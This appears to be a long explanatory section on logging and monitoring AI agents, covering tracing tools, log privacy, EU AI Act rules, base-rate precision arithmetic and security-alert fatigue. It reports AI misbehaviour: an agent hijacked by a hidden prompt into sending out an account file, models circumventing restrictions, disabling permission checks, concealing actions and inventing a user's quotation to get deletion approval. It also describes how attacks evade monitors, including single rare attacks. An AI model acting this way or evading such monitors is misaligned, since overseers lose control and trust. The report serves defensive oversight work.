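Researchers have built tools that make the connection on the machine itself. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, used eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the operating system's core. Their tool captures the agent's exchanges with the model before encryption or after decryption, along with the programs it starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. It then links a reply to an event by three clues:

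- The program that acted descends from the agent's own process.
- The event came shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the event.

A second AI model checks the combined record for suspicious activity. In one test, a project's instructions led an agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent send a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. The tool reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model classified the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. The tool slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average. Because it reads traffic on the machine, it could also detect model calls that bypass the gateway. But Zheng and colleagues reported case studies rather than a detection rate, so their work shows that the records can be combined but not how often doing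 so would catch an attack.

A script that runs at night would defeat at least two of those clues, because the system's scheduler launches it hours after the model's reply. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by following files. The tool marks the agent's process, and any program the agent starts inherits the mark. Any file that a marked program writes is also marked, and so is any program that later reads that file. If the billing agent wrote a cleanup script at 14:02 and the scheduler ran it at 02:00, the tool could trace the script's actions back to the agent.

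In a controlled scenario, the tool reconstructed a chain of this kind that was missing from the application's own trace. It slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. But a mark shows only that one thing may have influenced another, and marks can spread widely. When a marked program ends, the program that started it also gets the mark. Applied literally, this rule could mark the scheduler and every job it runs afterward. The tool also follows only programs and ordinary files, so evidence of the refund in a remote database would still have to come from that database's records.

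### The cost of keeping the text

The billing log now contains the production administrator's password. It appears in the prompt of call 4, in the command the model requested, and in the prompt of call 5, which repeats the conversation. If the run had lasted 40 calls, the password would appear in 37 prompts. Anyone who can search the log can find it, so a store built to detect misuse becomes a target. Changing the password makes those copies useless, but there is no equivalent fix for a customer's medical details or an employee's question about a grievance.

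Some logging tools don't record the text of prompts and replies by default. OpenObserve says that OpenTelemetry's conventions make this text optional because it routinely contains personal information. A company that keeps the default settings may store only metadata, such as times, models and token counts.

The per-request privacy settings in Cloudflare's gateway apply only to logs stored in the gateway, not to what its export feature sends elsewhere. A sender may therefore believe a prompt went unrecorded when the company's security system has a copy.

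An organization has workable options between keeping everything and keeping only counts. Software can replace each secret with a consistent label before storage, so an investigator can still see that the password in a command matches the one in the credentials file. The organization can delete full text after a few weeks and keep the metadata for longer, although misuse spread over a long period may be visible only in months of text. It can also require a second person's approval before anyone opens an employee's conversations.

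Data protection law also limits what an organization can keep in its logs. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a lawful basis for storing personal data in prompts, and may not keep it longer than the purpose of storing it requires. National employment law can add conditions. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behavior.

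### What the EU AI Act will require

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain purposes in employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. A billing team's coding agent probably would not qualify, but a tool that ranks job applicants generally would. A monitor that reads employees' prompts could also qualify, because the employment category includes systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' behavior.

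According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help identify risks, follow the system after release and monitor its operation. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organizations that use such systems, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

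None of these duties applies yet. The rules for the listed uses, such as employment, were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, one standard for high-risk systems has been published, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. Most high-risk systems already in use when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

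A log that meets these rules may still be bad at catching misconduct. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the Act prescribes no format or specific fields, so a company might comply without storing the prompts and tool calls that an investigator would need. The article also points out that a company with ordinary logs may be unable to prove six months later that nobody changed them. The five billing entries would be open to the same doubt if the developer, or an agent using the developer's access, could edit the gateway's stored logs.

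## Why do rare events produce mostly false alarms?

Even with a complete and readable log, a monitor has to find a few bad runs among a huge number of harmless ones. When bad runs are that rare, wrongly flagging even a small fraction of the harmless runs can produce hundreds of false alerts for every real one.

Medical tests have the same problem. Suppose a test is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Many people find this surprising because they commit the base-rate fallacy, which here means considering the test's accuracy but forgetting how rare the disease is.

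### The formula for precision

The same count works for a monitor. Let b be the base rate, the share of all runs that are bad. Let r be the monitor's recall and f its false positive rate. Out of N runs, bN are bad, and the monitor flags rbN of those. The other (1 − b)N runs are harmless, and it flags f(1 − b)N of them. Precision is the number of bad runs flagged divided by the number of all runs flagged, and N cancels:

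precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

This is a case of Bayes' theorem, which here converts the chance that a bad run triggers an alert (recall) into the chance that an alert comes from a bad run (precision).

When b is tiny, 1 − b is almost 1, so about half of the alerts are real when f is about equal to rb. If one run in 50,000 is bad, false alerts will outnumber real ones if the monitor flags more than about one harmless run in 50,000. Raising recall helps much less than reducing false alarms. Going from 50% to 100% recall only doubles the real alerts, while a more selective monitor might cut the false ones a hundredfold.

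### Axelsson's small computer site

Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen users and one security officer, whose machines write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions happen each day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000.

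Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two alarms in three to be real. With 70% recall, the share falls to 58%. If the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms are real. (Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so the detector makes 100,000 decisions a day.)

A longer version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared this requirement with test results for real detectors. Several had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so between one in 10 and one in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. Some others came close, including the best of the systems that match known attack patterns, but the detection rates of these pattern-matching systems fell sharply on new attacks.

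The figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on Axelsson's guess about how often intrusions happen. If they were a hundred times as common, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would be good enough. Axelsson called these probabilities subjective and wanted someone to measure them, but expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. A survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), cites one large security operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. That is a share of the alerts left after the detectors had discarded most of the traffic, not of all events.

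### A million agent runs a month

Suppose a large company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a month, 20 of them bad, and its monitor has 90% recall. The monitor flags 18 of the bad runs. The number of false alerts depends almost entirely on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 18 | About 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 18 | About 1,000 | 1.8% |
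| 0.01% | 18 | About 100 | 15% |
| 0.001% | 18 | About 10 | 64% |

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, one reviewer spending ten minutes on each alert would need most of a year to check a single month's alerts. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the workload becomes manageable, though most alerts are still false.

In practice, a company often has to start from the number of alerts its staff can read, because review capacity determines the false positive rate it can tolerate (*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, 2026). If the staff can read 200 alerts a month from a million runs, the rate has to stay near 0.02%. Some monitors can't be set that low. If a monitor scores runs from 0 to 10 and gives 0.5% of harmless runs a 10, any threshold that flags anything will produce at least 5,000 false alerts a month.

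It is also hard to confirm that a monitor has a false-alert rate this low. If it flags none of 1,000 harmless test runs, its true rate could still be around 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false alerts a month. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a company needs about 30,000 harmless runs with no false alerts. A large company has that many runs in a day, but someone has to check whether the flagged runs are harmless.

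A company can also raise the base rate by monitoring a smaller group of runs. Say 10,000 of the million runs access production passwords, and these include 15 of the 20 bad runs. Monitoring only that group with the same 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would give 13 or 14 true alerts and about 100 false ones. It would also miss the five bad runs outside the group, so this works only if the company is right about which runs are riskiest.

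The absence of an alert is less informative than it appears. With 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, only about one unflagged run in 500,000 is bad. But only one run in 50,000 was bad to begin with, so the risk is low mostly because bad runs are rare. A monitor that flagged nothing could be right about 99.998% of runs.

### Why test results look better

Researchers usually test monitors on collections with far more bad runs than any company would see. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' runs. In the test sets that mixed good and bad cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share.

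Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors on runs in which an agent may have followed instructions that an attacker planted in its tool results. One simple detector scored a random attacked run above a random harmless one 88% of the time. It caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless runs. At those rates, 80% of alerts would be real on a test set that is half attacks. That share falls to 7.6% when 2% of runs are attacks, and to 0.4% when 0.1% are. At the million-run company, where the base rate is 0.002%, only about one alert in 12,000 would be real.

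Precision also depends on the kind of harmless run. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", the test's more difficult harmless cases. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard. Abbasi and colleagues also ran a published AI monitor using Claude Sonnet 5.5. At the same attack rate, its precision would be 5% on one benchmark's runs and 32% on another's, largely because it flagged 31% of the harmless runs in the first and 4% in the second. A company whose agents open password files every day for good reasons should expect precision closer to 5% than to 32%.

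*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% to 99% for a detector of failed runs, but 87% of the runs in the test had failed. The paper warns that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates. Its main threshold allows a 10% false positive rate. If 1% of runs failed, a detector with that false positive rate would have a precision of 9% even if it caught every failure.

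### Calls, runs and account-days

A monitor can judge single model calls, whole runs, or everything one account does in a day, and the choice changes its precision. Suppose the million runs contain 20 calls each and come from 2,000 accounts over 20 working days. There are then 20 million calls and 40,000 account-days. If each of the 20 bad runs contains one bad call and falls on a different account-day, the same recall and false positive rate give very different results:

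| Unit | Units a month | Base rate | False alerts at 0.01% | Precision at 90% recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model call | 20,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2,000 | 0.9% |
| Run | 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | About 100 | 15% |
| Account-day | 40,000 | 1 in 2,000 | About 4 | 82% |

A company can't get the bottom row just by relabeling its alerts. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.01% of calls, and these errors are independent, it will flag about 0.2% of harmless runs and 5% of harmless account-days. Either way, the company still gets about 2,000 false alerts. Reaching 0.01% for account-days is much harder, because the monitor has to read about 500 calls together and wrongly flag only one in 10,000 harmless days.

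In practice, false alerts tend to cluster in the same episodes, so fewer episodes are flagged than if alerts were independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a detector for the moment when an agent gives in and leaks information. Flagging 5% of calls independently would put at least one flag in about 69% of episodes, but in the test 59% had one. This saves a little work for a reviewer who reads whole episodes. An organization that stops an agent at the first flag would still interrupt more than half of episodes, so the paper sets a separate, stricter threshold for halting.

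Longer units can provide better evidence. A stolen account may look ordinary in each run but strange over a day, because the thief asks about five projects the real owner never works on. Axelsson likewise noted that an intruder posing as a legitimate user may affect far more than ten records, so different kinds of intrusion call for different units. But alerts on longer units are less specific. Someone who receives a flagged account-day may have to read hundreds of calls to find the problem, instead of going straight to a flagged call.

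### Shortcuts are commoner than concealment

The base rate also depends on the kind of misconduct being monitored. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview sometimes ignored instructions in order to get around technical obstacles, usually openly. It found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of completions (single model replies), or fewer than two in a million.

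Published upper bounds on the rates of other kinds of misconduct are higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, reports that internal monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions and launching other agents with permission checks turned off in less than 0.001%.

If the million-run company's agents misbehaved at exactly the rates Anthropic gives as limits, they would circumvent a restriction in 2,000 of its 20 million calls and hide something in 40. A monitor with 90% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate per call would raise about 2,000 false alerts. It would also raise 1,800 true alerts for circumvention, so nearly half of those alerts would be real. For concealment it would raise only 36 true alerts, a precision of 1.8%. A team that finds the monitor useful for catching reckless agents could therefore still find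 it useless for catching deceptive ones.

These figures are upper limits for two different models, so they don't establish that shortcuts are exactly 50 times as common. The units also differ. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, also from April, reports cover-ups of rule violations in less than 0.001% of "interactions", each of which may include many completions. The categories overlap too. In one case that Anthropic counts as working around a restriction, Fable 5.1 needed the user's approval to delete something and made up a quotation from the user.

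The larger problem is that a monitor counts only what it catches. Suppose it catches half of all shortcuts and a tenth of all concealment. If it finds 50 times as many shortcuts as cases of concealment, shortcuts are only ten times as common. Anthropic's monitoring of Fable 5.1 found no sandbagging and no long-term strategic deception, but this is good evidence that they were absent only to the extent that the monitor would have recognized them.

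A single recall figure can also hide a monitor's failure to catch the most important bad runs. Suppose 19 of the company's 20 bad runs are reckless shortcuts and one is a deliberate, hidden change to a safety test. A monitor that catches 18 of the shortcuts has 90% recall even if it misses the hidden change, which the company would most want to find.

### Adding a second filter

The obvious remedy is to check each alert again before a person sees it. The second check can use more time and compute per run, because it reads perhaps 10,000 runs instead of a million. Anthropic does this, and as of April 2026 its second stage removed 95% of the flags from the prompt-and-reply monitor. When Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal attack exercise to a day's traffic, four were still flagged after the final stage.

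At the million-run company with a 1% false positive rate, a second filter with similar rates would cut false alerts from about 10,000 to 500 and true alerts from 18 to about 14. Precision would rise from 0.2% to nearly 3%, but the company would miss four more bad runs. The real loss could be much smaller or larger, since a result of four out of five is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 30% to 99%. Anthropic also says it regularly updates the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

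That calculation assumes the second filter removes the same share of every kind of false alert, which it often won't. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 false alerts come from database administrators' agents, which use production passwords legitimately. If the second filter is another AI model reading the same log, it may flag these runs for the same reason the first did. It could discard the other 6,000 false alerts and still leave these 4,000.

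Abbasi and colleagues' results suggest that shared errors are common. Three of their detectors used different information about the tool calls, yet all flagged the hard negatives more often than the ordinary harmless runs. Asking the same model the same question twice mainly removes random errors, so a second filter is most useful when it has information that the first one lacked. In the administrators' case, that might be a list of who may use which database, or the support ticket that approved the work.

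### Waiting for more signals

A monitor can also wait until an account or agent has triggered several alerts. Suppose one account in 50,000 belongs to a thief who misuses it every day, and the monitor judges each account once a day with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. An alert is 90 times as likely on the thief's account as on an honest one, so each alert multiplies the odds of theft by 90:

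| Consecutive days flagged | Chance that the account is stolen | Share of thieves flagged on every day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2% | 90% |
| 2 | 14% | 81% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% |

After three days the evidence is strong, but the thief has had that long to use the account. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats this as a problem of choosing the best time to act. It derives an optimal waiting time from the costs involved, along with a simpler rule that looks only a short way ahead. In simulations, the simpler rule did better than acting after a fixed number of alerts or using a policy based on Bayes' theorem alone.

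The multiplication is right only if the alerts on an honest account are independent. An administrator who triggers a false alert on Monday will probably trigger one on Tuesday by doing the same job, so three alerts in a row may result from the job rather than from theft. Comparing an account with others that do similar work helps with this. Waiting for more alerts doesn't help against a single destructive act, such as the deletion at PocketOS.

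### If the misconduct repeats

Repeated misconduct gives a monitor more chances to catch it. If the monitor catches each bad act independently with probability r, it has a 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ chance of catching at least one of k acts, the same formula as for sampled exchanges. A monitor with 30% recall therefore has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten acts.

A monitor that cannot recognize a certain kind of act will miss it however often an agent repeats it. When a METR staff member attacked Anthropic's monitor in an exercise, the monitor caught close to 0% of attempts that used the best human-designed strategy. If there is a 30% chance that a monitor cannot recognize what an agent is doing, the overall chance of detection cannot exceed 70%, no matter how many times the agent does it.

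In its April assessment, Anthropic relies partly on the monitor having several chances to catch an attack. It argues that if Mythos Preview ever attacked, meaning that it tried to carry out one of the dangerous plans in the assessment, it would probably do so more than once. In the supporting calculation, the model has n good opportunities and attacks at each one independently with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is highest when p = 1/n. For large n, that maximum is about 37%, so even a model that attacked at this rate would have about a 63% chance of attacking either never or at least twice. With three opportunities, that chance is 56%.

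The arithmetic is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Anthropic's. The 63% consists of a 37% chance of no attack and a 26% chance of two or more. Among models that attack at least once at that rate, only 42% attack again. After a first attack, a second is more likely than not only when the expected number of attacks is above about 1.26. The chance of another attack is 97% if the expected number is 5, and 5% if it is 0.1.

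Anthropic adds that a model would be unlikely to control its attack rate so precisely. In its tests, models could take an action at a chosen low rate when given an obvious source of randomness, but in more realistic settings they tended never to take it. This makes a carefully planned single attack less likely, but a model could still attack only in one very unusual situation, which might come up just once.

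That possibility also conflicts with the assumption of independence. Anthropic describes the decisions as only "roughly independent" and makes an exception for an attack that changes the model's training or instructions to discourage later attacks. Copies of one model may also reason alike, and so all attack in the same circumstances or all hold back. If they use the same method, a monitor that misses the first attack will probably miss the second.

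The argument is much stronger for reckless shortcuts, which don't depend on a plan. An agent that treats "please fix it" as permission to use a production password may do the same whenever a test fails in the same way. If that happens 20 times a month, a monitor that catches only 20% of such runs has a 99% chance of catching at least one. One confirmed case can be enough for the company to change the agent's instructions or remove its access to the password.

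## What does experience with security alerts say about human reviewers?

When a monitor flags a run, somebody has to decide whether anything bad happened. Many organizations already have a team that makes similar decisions about hacking, called a security operations center (SOC). It watches the organization's systems, sorts alerts and responds to attacks. Researchers have interviewed SOC analysts, counted their alerts and tested their judgment, though often on a small scale because companies rarely share such data.

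### False alarms and benign triggers

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 at seven security operations centers. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them." Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

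Three years earlier, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji et al., 2019) reported on interviews with 18 analysts and managers, 15 of whom said that false positives were not a major issue. The most common complaint was poor visibility, meaning that staff didn't know which devices were on the network or how they were connected.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a false positive. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that a false alarm, where the tool is wrong, differs from a "benign trigger," where the tool correctly detects something that turns out to be legitimate. For example, one SOC got a false alarm about a database attack every time a customer sold a drop table, a kind of furniture, because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data. An alert about an outdated version of Java is a benign trigger if the company knowingly keeps that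 version for a business reason. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the "99%" were benign triggers.

A better monitor can avoid false alarms, such as flagging a run because the word "password" appears in a help page. But it will still produce benign triggers, such as alerts about database administrators' agents that use production passwords. The company could exempt those agents, but a thief with an administrator's key would then be exempt too. A manager in Kokulu and colleagues' study described this trade-off, saying that it was possible to eliminate every false positive, but that doing so would mean missing some real attacks.

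Both studies recruited participants largely through personal contacts and senior managers, so they are better evidence of how analysts think about alerts than of how often each kind occurs.

### A count of 115 million alerts

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, measured the mix directly. They obtained 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing center, covering 2018 to 2022, and sorted the most recent 14.4 million by cause:

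| Cause of the alert | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Legitimate activity, correctly detected | 49% |
| Attack that failed | 27% |
| Unknown | 24% |
| Successful attack | 0.01% |

The unknown group could include attacks that the SOC missed. The center also keeps much of its network open to outside researchers, so a company with a strict firewall might see a different mix.

Reviewers should take a failed attack by the company's own agent more seriously than a stranger's scan. Most failed attacks at the supercomputing center were strangers scanning the network, which happens constantly. If a permission check blocks an agent from running a forbidden command, the attempt does no damage, but the agent may try again somewhere without a check.

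After software automatically handled 45% of the alerts, about 13,800 a day remained for the SOC's nine members. If all nine had worked eight hours every day and done nothing else, they would have had 19 seconds for each alert. Even reading every network alert would not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

Working hours also affected when attacks were discovered. In the center's incident reports, discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m., although the SOC operated around the clock. In November 2021, an attacker broke into a database server at 3:42 a.m. The first alert came two minutes later, but no analyst recognized the attack until 7:11, by which time the system had raised about 1,100 alerts. Reviewers could be similarly slow to notice misbehavior by AI agents that work overnight.

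### How many alerts go uninvestigated?

Most of the newer figures come from companies that sell alert-handling software and benefit if security teams look overwhelmed. Chuvakin collected many such statistics in *Anton's Alert Fatigue* and called much of the data "befuddling, conflicting and useless."

Four recent sources illustrate the problem. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports on a study that the vendor Crogl commissioned. Kohgadai's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) presents a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* covers a Vectra AI survey of 1,450 respondents. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) comes from a training organization, but a vendor sponsored it.

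| Source | Vendor involved | Alerts a day | Share not investigated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TechSpective | Crogl | 4,330 on average | 63% |
| Kohgadai | Prophet Security | Median of about 100 | 28% |
| Techzine | Vectra AI | No figure | 63% |
| SANS Institute | TandemTrace | No survey figure | Nearly half |

A few organizations with a huge number of alerts can pull an average far above the median, and companies may also count alerts differently. But the sources all report that a large share of alerts goes uninvestigated. Teams should skip trivial alerts to spend time on serious ones, but 60% of respondents in the Prophet Security survey said that an alert nobody had investigated later became an incident, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts*.

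### Ten reviewers for 18 bad runs

The million-run company would face a similar workload. At a 1% false positive rate, it would get roughly 10,000 alerts a month. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, which is full-time work for ten people. Only 18 of the alerts would be real, so the company would spend about 93 hours of review for each real one.

Ten people would be a large team for this purpose. The most common size of a fully staffed SOC is 2 to 10 people (Crowley, 2025, *SANS SOC Survey 2025*), and they already have other alerts to read.

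Ten minutes may also be too little. The median security investigation in Kohgadai's survey took around 45 minutes, and at that pace the company would need 45 reviewers. Agent runs are also long. Cloudflare's average request is 12,000 tokens, or roughly 9,000 words, which takes more than half an hour to read. A monitor can save time by pointing to the suspicious step, but a reviewer who reads only that step may miss that the user gave permission for it three steps earlier.

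If the false positive rate falls to 0.1%, one person can handle the ten-minute reviews. A company can hire more reviewers to make up for a somewhat imprecise monitor, but few could hire enough to make up for one that is wrong ten times as often.

### Rare targets are easier to miss

People also become worse at finding things that seldom appear. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and are more likely to answer that nothing is there.

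Training does not reliably remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

The evidence from specialists is mixed. In a 2003 laboratory study, Gur and colleagues varied the share of abnormal chest images from 2% to 28% and found no significant effect on how well readers told normal from abnormal. But this measure can stay the same even if readers become more reluctant to report abnormalities and so miss more of them.

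An experiment with email may be a better comparison, since reading a log is different from searching an image. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people 300 messages in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1%. However, the participants were doing clerical work, whereas alert reviewers know their job is to look for trouble.

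If the million-run company's reviewers missed 30% of the real alerts, they would recognize about 13 of the 18. The combined recall of the monitor and reviewers would be 63%, down from 90% for the monitor alone, even with enough staff to open every alert.

### Right answers without good reasons

Researchers have studied alert fatigue extensively. Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues reviewed this research in *Alert fatigue in security operations centres* (2025), and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* draws on 87 core studies of AI tools for screening alerts. Researchers have paid much less attention to whether analysts can justify their decisions. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) searched 257 documents and found little on that question.

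*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* is a field study of 12 employees at one security operations center (SOC). The employees judged whether real alarms from their own workplace indicated a security problem. They were right 83% of the time but rarely gave a correct justification.

Experienced people often make good decisions they can't explain, but an alert dismissed without an explanation is hard to check. If a reviewer closes an alert about the billing agent with the note "looks normal," a colleague can't tell whether the reviewer confirmed that the developer had permission or just guessed.

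The 83% figure also doesn't measure how many real problems the analysts would catch. A reviewer at the company with a million runs who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.8% of the time but would catch no real problems.

### When people see the alert and do nothing

In 2013, attackers broke into the network of Target, a US retailer, and installed malware to steal customers' card data. A malware detector that Target had bought for $1.6 million a few months earlier raised an alarm. Target's security operations center in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action, as Alahmadi and colleagues recount. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off.

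The evidence that alert fatigue caused this failure is weak, although writers on the subject often cite the case. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been skeptical of the alarm, while Kokulu and colleagues write that the reasons are unknown. The case shows that a correct alert can pass one human check and still have no effect.

Anthropic described a related failure in August 2026, in how it vetted environments for reinforcement learning. Some environments have flaws that let a model cheat, and the company has found that these flaws contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and a person had to rule on each flag. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than its systems could vet them.

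Reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed flagged environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic did not say how many times this happened or why. The rarity of real problems probably doesn't fully explain these mistakes, because when the company froze changes for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems.

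Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. That should prevent some mistakes, but each decision may take longer, so the queue could grow unless the monitors also raise fewer false alarms. The company expects to work with the environments' owners to make its systems more precise.

How managers measure reviewers can also encourage mistakes. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Analysts at firms that monitor other companies may have the opposite incentive. Several described pressure to report anything suspicious, because missing an attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. A company that pays people to review agent runs could create either problem.

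### How often victims hear from someone else

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers break-ins that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated during 2025. The victim organizations first found evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. An outside party told them in 34%, and the attacker did in the other 14%, often to demand a ransom.

So nearly half of these victims learned of the intrusion from someone else, even though security monitoring has had decades to mature. The sample isn't representative, because it includes only cases that Mandiant investigated. It leaves out intrusions that the company never noticed, and may leave out those that the company stopped within an hour without outside help.

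The median intruder was present for 14 days before discovery, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. The IT workers are the closer comparison for a misbehaving agent, since they use access their employer gave them and much of their activity looks like ordinary work.

Intruders can also go undetected for longer than organizations keep their logs. Kutscher (2026) notes in *M-Trends 2026* that intruders using one espionage tool went undetected for nearly 400 days, while many organizations delete logs after 90 days. A company that deleted its inference logs on the same schedule could discover such a long-running case and be unable to find out how it began.

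Organizations discover some security problems through reports from users. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 77% of respondents said user reports trigger a response from their SOC, close to the 78% who named automated SIEM alerts. Similarly, a developer who notices a strange refund by an AI agent may be as useful as a monitor, provided the developer knows whom to tell.

### Does AI triage remove the bottleneck?

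One reply is that AI can now investigate the alerts, and there is good evidence that it saves time. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts who used a product from the vendor Dropzone AI finished investigations 45% to 61% faster than those without it, and were 22% to 29% more accurate. But the scenarios were simulated, so the analysts didn't have a normal day's queue of alerts.

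Reports from working teams are also positive, but they come from vendors. In Kohgadai's survey, 72% of the teams already using AI said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. Expert Insights adds that 18% reported a cut of more than half. However, 46% of the teams that built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them. Stellar Cyber, another vendor, reported that its product closed 64% of false positives and escalated 15% of true positives in live use.

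If the million-run company halved its review time, it would need five people instead of ten. If an AI closed 64% of the false alerts and people read the rest at the old speed, about 3,600 would remain, which would take 600 hours to review. Either change would save a lot of time, but only a well-staffed team could do the remaining work.

Many security teams already use AI and still have a backlog. In the study that TechSpective describes, 57% of the organizations with a SOC had deployed AI in it, yet analysts investigated only 37% of alerts. The backlog might have been worse without AI, so these figures don't prove that the AI failed. How teams use AI may also limit its benefit. Of the 444 people in Crowley's 2026 survey, 79% used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had made them a defined part of the SOC's work. Crowley warns that the biggest risk is an analyst who trusts a bad tool.

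AI models have improved since most of these teams answered the surveys, and a current model might close nearly all the alerts on its own. People would then have to check the alerts the AI closed. Suppose it closes 9,900 of the 10,000 alerts, including 2 of the 18 real ones. A reviewer who checks 100 closed alerts at random has about a 2% chance of finding either mistake. For an even chance of finding at least one, the company would have to check about 2,900 closed alerts, which would take about 480 hours at ten minutes each.

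## How well do automated monitors find bad runs in the logs?

Human reviewers see only what a monitor selects. A monitor can apply fixed rules, detect unusual behavior, or use an AI model to read the text, and many systems combine these methods.

### Three methods on the billing run

A fixed rule flags any log entry that matches a pattern someone wrote in advance. In the billing run, a coding agent opened a credentials file in call 3 and asked to run a test on the production database in call 4. A rule against opening files with "credentials" in the name would catch call 3 almost instantly and at almost no cost, but it would also flag every agent that opens such files as part of its job. A sequence rule is more selective because it requires two events in the same run, such as opening a credentials file and then running a command on the production database.

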